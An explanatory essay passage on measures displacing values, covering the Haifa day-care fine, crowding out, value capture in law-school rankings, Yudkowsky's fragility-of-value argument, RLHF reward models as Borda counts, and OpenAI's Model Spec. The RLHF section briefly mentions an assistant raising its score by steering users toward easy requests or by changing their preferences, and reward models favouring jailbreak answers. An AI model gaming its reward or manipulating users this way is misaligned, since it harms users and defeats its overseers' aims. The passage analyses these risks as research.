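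Clark argues mainly that the estimates are too uncertain, and he lists the choice of discount rate as one source of uncertainty. He has a point about false precision, given how much the figures above vary. But leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and none of the weights or discount rates in this debate produces a value of zero, even if only Americans are counted. In Lang's model, the United States would choose a world price of $30 out of self-interest, assuming every other country paid it too.

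In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and its analysis included no climate costs. It argued that the repeal would change temperatures by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The agency put the benefit to Americans at up to $1 trillion over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August by the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the repeal for cars and other light vehicles alone will cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. The missing climate costs explain only part of the gap, because the EPA also counted just the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings.

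## Day-care fines and law-school rankings: evidence that simple measures displace values

While the disputes over Negishi weights and discount rates are about what goes into a model, the replacement objection is about whether people come to care about a model's score instead of what the score stands for. Researchers have mostly tested this with fines, payments and rankings, which are simpler than welfare functions.

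### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes what happened in 1998 when private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents for arriving late. Before the fine, the contract said that the centres closed at 4 p.m. but didn't mention any consequence for late pickup. If a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child. Parents rarely came after 4:30.

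For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups at ten centres. They then chose six centres at random, and these put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres charged nothing and served as a control group. The fines went onto the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the owner kept the money, not the teacher who had waited. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and illegal parking cost 75, so the fine was small but not trivial. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped it without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. Their records give these weekly averages per centre:

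| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

The result contradicts the usual theory of deterrence, under which people do less of something when a penalty is added and nothing else changes. A parent weighs another ten minutes at work against the disadvantages of being late. A fine of 10 shekels adds to those disadvantages, so it should make some parents more punctual and nobody less so. The fine of 2 that stopped the fishing crews from overfishing was based on the same reasoning. In Haifa, lateness more than doubled after the day-care centres introduced the fine, and it stayed high after they removed it.

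Late pick-ups rose from an average of 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before it, to 17.2 by the fourth. Most pick-ups were still on time. If every child attended five days a week, the share that were late rose from about 5% to about 11%. The counts don't show whether many parents were late now and then or a few were late almost every day.

### A price or a piece of information

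Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that the fine changed how parents saw coming late. Before the fine, a late parent was relying on a teacher's kindness, which people feel they shouldn't exploit. Once lateness cost 10 shekels, the extra care looked like a service parents could buy as often as it suited them. The replacement objection would predict this change, in which a price replaces an obligation.

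This explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks. Once the price was gone, parents should have gone back to treating the teacher's time as a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal.

On the second explanation, parents learned from the fine how little the centre could do to them. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so a parent might have feared that a centre would eventually expel the child of someone who was often late. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which a severe owner can expel a child and a mild one can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness below the level that would provoke a severe owner. When an owner responds with a fine, parents conclude that she is mild. They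 then come as late as they like whenever the extra time is worth more than 10 shekels to them. They still know she is mild after she drops the fine, so they keep coming late.

This accounts for all three periods without any change in what parents value. It also fits the gradual increase, since parents would gradually test how much lateness the centre would tolerate. Another possibility is that the fine could have moved parents from an equilibrium with few late parents to one with many. A teacher already waiting with one child loses little by waiting with a second, so parents may have less reason to be punctual when others are late.

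Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either main explanation. If the second is right, parents had been coming on time because they were afraid of how the centre would respond to lateness, not out of consideration for the teacher, so the fine displaced no value.

Another of their experiments gives some support to the first explanation. People answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee of 60 shekels, and some were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including the people promised nothing extra. The experiment involved no punishment for people to learn about, although the tiny payment might have suggested that the experimenters didn't care much about the answers.

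*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the explanations. The experimenters paid people in advance for a task, and anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some faced no fine for this, some a low one, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work, with the money going to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, because people who had shown more concern for others did less when there was a fine and more selfish people did more.

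When the fine went to the experimenter instead, and so could no longer look like compensation, it made the more considerate people perform better. This is good evidence that a fine can work as a price. It doesn't establish that the fine in Haifa worked that way, because the money there went to the owner, who had a contract with the parents but wasn't the one who had waited. *Fee vs Fine* reports a similar split. Penalties weakened some people's restraint and led others to stop taking money. They also changed what people thought the social norm was, which partly explains both reactions.

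### Payments that crowd out motives, and payments that don't

Economists say that a payment or fine "crowds out" a motive when it weakens people's other reasons for acting well. This doesn't always happen. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers, including some in Israel, ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Running a red light already carried a fine, so the increase raised an existing price rather than introducing one. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would have made the Haifa parents punctual.

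The research on payments goes back to Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying for blood would drive away altruistic donors. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, found that surveys and laboratory experiments tended to support him, but studies of what donors actually did pointed the other way. In those studies, T-shirts, gift cards and time off work brought in more blood, and donors gave no less after a reward ended than they had before it began. The review puts more trust in the field studies because people answering a hypothetical question may say whatever sounds respectable. That criticism doesn't apply to the Haifa day-care study, because the researchers there observed what parents actually did at closing time.

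The most thorough test of whether payments damage values comes from Sweden. In 2021 researchers offered 1,131 people 200 kronor (about $24) to get a first COVID-19 vaccination within 30 days, and compared them with 3,888 people who were offered nothing. The offer raised uptake by four percentage points. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that it made people less likely to get unpaid second and third doses or to give blood, or that it weakened their sense of a moral duty to get vaccinated. The results rule out even fairly small effects. The researchers asked about the value itself and had a comparison group, as a test of the replacement objection requires. But they studied a single payment for one injection, which is a much briefer experience than living with a ranking for years.

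Other reviews also find little crowding out:

- **Conservation.** Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources. Payments increased conservation and did not undermine it once they stopped. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that the methods behind these experiments limit how widely the result applies.
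- **Open-source software.** Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined 41 studies of people who contribute to free software and similar projects. Contributors who were paid or cared about money tended to enjoy the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), whereas crowding out should make them enjoy it less. Firms may simply hire volunteers who already like the work, so this can't show what pay does to any one person.

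A recent experiment in rural Senegal contrasts with these. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, had 2,058 people play two donation games with real money. In one, donors received a private benefit that grew with their gift up to a threshold and then stopped. People who would have given more than the threshold anyway had no direct reason to change their gift, because they received nothing extra for the amount above it. Yet people who had given more than the threshold without the incentive gave 13% less with it.

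This group was bound to include some people who gave unusually generously in one game by chance, and they might have given less in the other anyway. Lancker and colleagues answer that chance should have the same effect in either order, but the drop was strong only when the incentive came second. This difference also suggests that the effect mostly disappears once the incentive is removed, unlike the lateness in Haifa. But Gneezy and Rustichini followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, so nobody knows how long that lateness lasted.

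The mixed results make more sense if crowding out depends on what people were like beforehand. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, reviewed the psychological experiments and found strong evidence that rewards undermine motivation for simple tasks that people were already keen to do. In the economics studies, they found this effect where the parties' interests conflict. The parents in Haifa fit both descriptions, since about 95% of pick-ups had been on time and every late one took up part of a teacher's afternoon. In Senegal, too, the most generous people reacted most. The average effect can therefore look harmless even when the people who held the value lose some of it.

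Crowding out is also consistent with people maximising utility. *Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect* (Bruers, 2024) covers a dozen models in which a utility maximiser becomes less helpful when paid. A modeller can therefore revise the simple deterrence theory after seeing how people respond to a fine, but a planner deciding whether to introduce one needs to know in advance which model applies.

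### Value capture

Rankings and step counts work more like feedback than payment, and feedback can increase motivation. In the experiments covered by *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), people who received positive feedback on a task became more interested in it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different worry in *Value Capture* (2024) and again in his book *The Score* (2026), which is that people can stay highly motivated while a measure changes what they are trying to do.

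He calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. His main example comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, the schools had different missions. Some favoured academic research, some prepared students for corporate work, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people, and choosing among such different schools often made them think about why they wanted to study law.

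The second condition is that their surroundings offer an explicit version of the value, usually a simplified and numerical one. The magazine ranked every school on a single list, based mostly on its new students' grades and admission-test scores and on how many of its graduates had jobs. The ranking didn't count work with a poor community.

Value capture happens when people also meet the third condition, which is that they adopt this version unchanged and let it dominate their decisions in that part of life. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that most wanted to get into the "best" school they could, which they took to mean the highest ranked.

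Nguyen treats the schools differently from the students. A school that kept to its own mission fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave in to the pressure. An administrator could give in without changing her values. *Rating the Rankings*, in *Contexts*, describes university staff responding to the yearly results with anything from champagne to emergency meetings, although most educators resent the lists and criticise their methods.

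Incentives and values are harder to separate among the students. Employers also look at a school's rank, so an applicant who chooses by rank may just want a good job. Nguyen accepts this about some applicants, but reports that a majority seemed to care about the ranking directly. He calls the effect on students a clear example, which seems too confident, because people who discuss admissions online may care more about rank than other applicants do, and there was no similar group choosing without a ranking. Better evidence would be students picking the higher-ranked of two schools even when the other clearly suited their plans better.

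Nguyen's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, avoids part of this problem. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list. No concrete reward depended on their rank, though they may have wanted the prestige. The case still weakens a common defence of formal models, that their limits are openly stated, because the committee's warning made little difference.

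Value capture can also be hard for the person affected to notice. Nguyen describes an academic who would always say she cares about truth and understanding, but judges each of her articles by how often others cite it. He calls this application capture. Her answers to a survey about her values wouldn't change, so surveys like those in Sweden could miss it. Researchers would have to compare what she says with what she chooses to work on. Leslie (2023), in *Seduced By The Machine*, likes Nguyen's argument but finds him slightly vague about what he means by "values", and that vagueness makes it harder to design such a test.

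Nguyen makes an exception for measures that people keep under review. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might count steps for a few months, then ask whether it has helped, and stop or add other goals if it hasn't. An applicant who hopes to reform immigration law might want a well-ranked school for the influence it brings, but would accept a somewhat lower rank for better training in activism. Neither is captured, because both still judge the measure by their fuller values. Oregon's commissioners similarly reconsidered their first formula when they saw how it had ranked tooth caps.

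Reviewing the measure matters more than having chosen it freely. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and Nguyen agrees that this often works. He objects that ready-made values may fit a person badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came to enjoy the sport. Someone who sticks to the scale whatever happens can't learn from experience in this way.

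### From rankings to moral models

None of these studies looked at people using a welfare function. The parents faced a charge, and the applicants saw a list that employers and other applicants were also using. By contrast, a minister who reads a recommended carbon price in a report can ignore it, and nobody scores her by it. Someone who finds Harsanyi's theorem convincing may also go on treating friends as before.

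The evidence is more relevant where a model's output becomes an official target. A health agency that reports its results in QALYs every year and promotes managers who raise the total would be much like the law schools. Even then, the managers might be responding to incentives without having changed their minds about health. To find out, researchers could give planners decisions where a single welfare score is plainly misleading, and compare the choices of those who had worked with the score with the choices of those who had seen only the separate results.

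### What people gain from a fixed measure

Nguyen doubts that replacing the law-school ranking with a better measure would help, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was larger in poor country than in a fertile valley. A king who gave each soldier a hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each of them ten acres. But only local people could say how big a hide was in each place, so a distant government couldn't manage land in hides and preferred acres.

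The same example also shows an advantage of the acre, which is that anyone can measure it. A local official who decides what counts as a hide can favor his cousin, and an outsider will struggle to prove it. Rankings may help in a similar way. An applicant with lawyers in the family could always find out which schools employers respected, and a published list gives some of that knowledge to everyone else.

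A shared measure also makes decisions easier to justify in public. Nguyen counts this among the attractions of metrics, since people with little in common can understand them. He worries that this gives an unfair advantage to whatever has a number attached, because people tend to trust information they find easy to take in. But an official's unwritten judgement, like that of an insurer's medical director, is hard to contest.

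Nguyen accepts that a common measure is sometimes worth the loss of fit, as in cutting carbon dioxide emissions, where countries can't share out the cuts unless they all count the same thing. He thinks a common measure offers much less in matters of taste. He therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on the largest scale and others in small communities or on their own. This is sensible, but the same number often has to be used on several scales at once. Grades let an employer compare applicants from different schools, and a school that issues them for that purpose can't easily stop its students from caring about them.

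## Giving an AI system one goal: can a simple formula stand for human values?

The climbers and law-school applicants in Nguyen's examples could always stop and reconsider the measure they were following. In his 2007 essay *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a goal that people might be unable to take back. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept meeting people who thought they had found the one simple goal that would ensure the safety of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A utility function here is a formula that scores possible futures, and the AI tries to bring about the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky argued that no short formula would work, because people value many things that don't reduce to one another.

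### What a short formula would sacrifice

Yudkowsky thinks evolution left people with "a thousand shards of desire", such as a mother's love for her daughter, which doesn't depend on her working out that it serves some more basic goal. An AI that gave us everything we want except control over our own lives would create a familiar kind of dystopia.

Some people Yudkowsky met proposed complexity as the single goal. When he asked what would happen to parental love, they answered that parent-child relationships are very complex, so the AI would encourage them. Yudkowsky points out that an AI looking for complexity would then check whether anything else was more complex. He adds that people who defend complexity because it leads to parental love show that they value the love. If they really valued complexity, they would say that a mother's love matters only because it makes the world more complex.

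Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, later set out the argument as three claims: human values consist of many independent facts, no simple principle generates them all, and a slightly wrong specification can lose most of what matters. He illustrates the first claim with an AI asked to produce worthwhile happiness. It proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and when corrected again, a person in a perfect simulation. Each correction gives the AI information it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

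To support the second claim, he compares human values to a string of data. Hardly any random 1,000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes, so he argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail too. This comparison is weak, because values aren't random and some complicated-looking things do follow from short rules. His better evidence is the record of past failures to simplify values, such as Bentham's reduction of everything to pleasure.

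The third claim, that value is fragile, is the most alarming. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. Whether this is plausible depends on how far the AI can go and how values combine. Suppose a society divides 100 units of resources equally between happiness and freedom, and an AI's formula counts only happiness. Here are three possible divisions, scored by the AI's formula and by two guesses at what people really value:

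| | Happiness 50, freedom 50 | Happiness 60, freedom 40 | Happiness 100, freedom 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's formula | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 14.14 | 14.07 | 10.00 |
| Product | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0 |

An AI that can move only 10 units does little harm under either formula. A more powerful one moves all the units, and people lose 29% of the value if the sum of square roots is right and all of it if the product is right. The fragility claim therefore holds only if people have many values and at least some of them are worthless without the others, as happiness arguably is if nobody is conscious to feel it.

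Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), doesn't think the argument that human values are fragile is conclusive. As he reconstructs it, a slightly wrong formula can agree with the right one about familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set of options, where the two may disagree. He says that defenders of the argument need to explain when and why that happens. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly wrong values, such as values that leave out boredom or contact with reality, are quite specific.

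Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as worthless. If small differences in values ruin everything, then giving those friends unlimited power would be about as bad as giving it to a misaligned AI. So would giving it to your future self after a book had slightly changed your mind. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that. If he is right, a future can still be good despite some kinds of error in the values that shape it, and anyone designing an AI needs to know which kinds.

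### Whether reflection would make values simpler

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that even if evolution gave people many desires, they wouldn't necessarily endorse all of them after careful thought. He said he felt boredom, for example, but saw no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference about the future. Someone with a strong intuition that morality is simple might drop many such desires on reflection and end up with some form of utilitarianism. It could then make sense for that person to work out the exact formula and program it into an AI.

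Dai claimed only that the argument from evolution fails to show that human values are complex, not that they are simple. This seems right. But others replied that even utilitarians have no theory precise enough to program. They would need to say which physical processes count as pleasure and how to compare infinitely large worlds, and a mistake about either could be disastrous. Another difficulty is that people who start with different intuitions may reach different conclusions. On reflection, someone who distrusts simplification will keep complicated values that someone who likes it will give up.

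Spencer Greenberg and Amber Dawn Ace doubt that anyone has given up all but one of their values. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, say that only the total of happiness minus suffering matters. Greenberg asks them whether they would let someone they love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. This would spare an average of 1.01 strangers for each loved one who suffers, but he expects most people to refuse. He thinks self-described utilitarians also value truth, their friends and their own happiness for their own sake. He has seen several of them burn out after trying to suppress those other values.

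Greenberg's evidence comes mostly from his own conversations. A few acquaintances are weak evidence about a whole movement, and he admits that he can't prove nobody values only utility. A utilitarian can also reply that she has many desires but only one moral obligation. Greenberg accepts this reply from people who believe in objective moral truth but thinks it makes little sense from those who don't. One commenter on his essay objected that philosophers have good answers to that criticism. If Greenberg is right about the burnout, the replacement objection fits the people who suffered it fairly well, because they treated a theory's single value as if it were all they cared about.

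### Fitting a score to people's choices

Yudkowsky was criticizing short formulas. He notes that a utility function can have any number of terms. Developers now commonly learn one from data instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers from a language model and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

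The usual formula for fitting the scores is

probability of choosing A over B = e^s(A) ÷ (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the scores. If people choose A 60% of the time, A's score must be higher by the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

Suppose that 60 people slightly prefer A, with a strength of 1, and 40 people strongly prefer B, with a strength of 3. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A gets 60 choices and B gets 40, so A gets the higher score. Adding up the strengths would favour B by 120 to 60. The scores would still differ by 0.41 if the minority's strength were 300. Adding strengths requires a common unit for different people's preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide either. But RLHF still compares people's preferences, because it counts every choice equally, however much depends on it.

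Choices can reveal some information about the strength of people's preferences if people make more mistakes when they care less. If each person chooses according to the formula above, those who prefer A with a strength of 1 pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B with a strength of 3 pick it 95% of the time. A then wins only 46% of the choices, and B gets the higher score. This correction is limited because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If 80 people prefer A with a strength of 1 and 20 prefer B with a strength of 100, A still wins 58% of the choices, although the strengths add up to 2,000 for B and only 80 for A.

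*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most customers get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

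### A voting rule nobody chose

With more than two answers, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by how often, on average, people prefer them to the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model that can fit any scores.) This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

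| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, yet including C in the comparisons changes which answer the model learns to give.

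A seemingly technical choice changes the recommendation, which meets the first part of the test for a hidden value commitment. Developers would have to know they were using the Borda count to defend it. They could then argue that it is a reasonable compromise, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A wins. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but a political group that could supply many raters would have a reason to.

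Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree, or that their choices depend on information missing from the model's data. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful and honest an answer was, while others had judged whether it avoided responding to harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without being told which raters had used which standard. When the researchers penalised answers with uncertain scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The method is useful for finding disagreements, but developers still have to decide how to resolve them, as in the Pell Grant example.

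### How common the approach is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026) that 87% of the papers they reviewed used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, sorted them by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers never defined values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them.

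The 87% figure probably overstates how common the approach is in AI safety research. The four starting papers are all closely tied to learning from human feedback, so the papers that cite them are likely to use it too. Smart and colleagues say the result is unsurprising because maximising a score is part of the method. Their readers agreed on this question 84% of the time, which is reasonable. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper described values in a "thin" way, as bare quantities, or a "thick" way, as part of a social setting. The finding that two-thirds of the papers were thin therefore deserves less weight.

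Smart and colleagues also claim that researchers come to confuse their idealised picture of human values with the values themselves. This is a version of the replacement objection, but reading papers can't establish it, because a researcher may use preferences for being easy to collect while knowing that they are a substitute. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

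### Why a better record of preferences might not be enough

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the idea that an AI should satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's. This objection applies however developers add up preferences.

A recorded preference doesn't include the reason for it. A rater might choose an answer because it is honest or because it is flattering, and the recorded choice is the same. A system needs to know the reason to act well when honesty and flattery conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps, in which people first judge the options by separate values, then weigh those values against each other where they can, and then choose.

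Scores can also leave out relevant past events. In standard reinforcement learning, the total is a sum of scores for each moment, and each moment's score depends only on the current situation and action. But whether you should meet a friend at noon may depend on what you promised last week. The score can reflect that promise only if the description of the current situation includes it.

People can't rank some options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good. A single score would have to rank them or call them equal.

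A common argument for complete preferences is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone can't rank a city job against a country job, but would prefer either with higher pay. She might swap a well-paid city job for the country job, then swap that for the city job at lower pay, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This makes the completeness axiom, which Harsanyi's theorem needs, harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Developers can therefore choose whether to give an AI a complete ranking, though the argument doesn't show that an AI with one would be bad.

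People's preferences also change, sometimes because they have adapted to oppression or addiction. An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences might do so more easily by changing them. Similarly, an assistant judged by its total score over many tasks can raise that score by steering its user towards easy requests.

### What a learned score can hold

The best defence of RLHF is that a learned score can contain far more detail than any rule a person could write. Yudkowsky's own comparison supports this. He said that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule to recognise pictures of cats, which he called impossible. But computers now recognise cats very well, because programmers trained them on examples instead of writing rules. His thesis was also limited to AIs that must work without learning anything more from people. A reward model trained on a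 great many judgements might learn that most people would refuse the wire in the brain, even if none of them could define happiness.

Using a reward model largely answers the objection that a formula is too short, because the model can take thousands of considerations into account. It must still combine them into one number for each answer, so the objection about trade-offs remains. Omissions also become harder to find. Anyone can see that a formula for happiness has no term for freedom, but nobody can check whether a reward model neglects the Pell Grant by reading it.

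Yudkowsky also warns that an AI that has learned to behave well in familiar situations may behave badly in new ones. An AI that learns to reason well about one set of facts can often reason well about others, because the same few principles apply everywhere. He thinks morality has no similarly small set of principles. Even an AI that recognises what people value won't necessarily pursue it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of the defence. They think a single score is fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. They also note that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. RLHF therefore already teaches models something like the norms of a job, although researchers describe it as learning preferences. This concession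 makes their position more plausible, but it means part of their complaint is about how researchers describe RLHF.

### Replacing preferences with norms and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, admits that some choices have no best answer, and refuses to help harm others. The people affected would agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that copyright holders could veto a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users said they would enjoy it. They also suggest that the people most exposed to a harm could have more say in judging it.

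These proposals are attractive, but someone must still decide who gets a veto, since giving one to every affected group could rule out almost everything. Agreement also tends to favour people with something to bargain with, as it does in Gauthier's theory. The proposals' advantage over an ordinary reward model is that developers would have to make these decisions deliberately.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to companies and governments. On a social network, for example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily users, and then quarterly revenue. This resembles Nguyen's value capture. The paper recommends that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and how it relates to other values.

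They also have doubts about plain written principles. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. And they think people asked to write down their values often produce political slogans.

Their main example of an alternative is Moral Graph Elicitation. In one case, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. In a survey of preferences, people would disagree about what she should do, and if asked for principles, they might answer "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when deciding how to answer her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The method counts these criteria as values unless they are only a means to something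 else.

This may help people find common ground, but the filter is a value judgement. Someone who says that the girl should follow biblical teaching may mean exactly that, and may think kindness matters less. Recording only what this person would pay attention to could leave out the value they hold most firmly. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

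### Several values and a need for judgement

Leading developers now publish written guidance that lists several values. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values:

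- **Faithfulness to human intent**, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimisation** means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable results of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** cover what the model knows, does and is unsure about.
- **Human agency** means helping people to make sense of their situation and reach their own decisions.
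- **Care** means considering the situation of anyone the work affects, keeping to the norms of the setting or profession, and being dependable.

The Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The Chinese-language news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网科技, 2026) compares the approach to the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models.

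This guidance is much closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend than to the single goals Yudkowsky criticised. No amount of helpfulness can outweigh a firm boundary, which works like the very large penalty a planner can attach to breaking a duty. Where no firm boundary applies, the model has to weigh the values in context. This is hard in the case of the student with the take-home exam, because faithfulness to her intent seems to favour giving her the answers, human agency favours helping her learn the subject, and care for academic norms may favour refusing.

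Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one, which he thought was solid. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Examples of conflicts between values would be the closest a written document comes to welfare weights, because they would show how much of one value OpenAI is willing to give up for another.

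Training may still use a single number even when developers start with a list of values. If they train a model to follow the Spec by scoring its answers, someone or something must combine the five values into each score. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, quotes the company's admission that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Users can read the five values and complain when a model neglects one, which they couldn't do with a reward model. But they can't recalculate the model's answer, just as outsiders couldn't recalculate Oregon's 1991 list.
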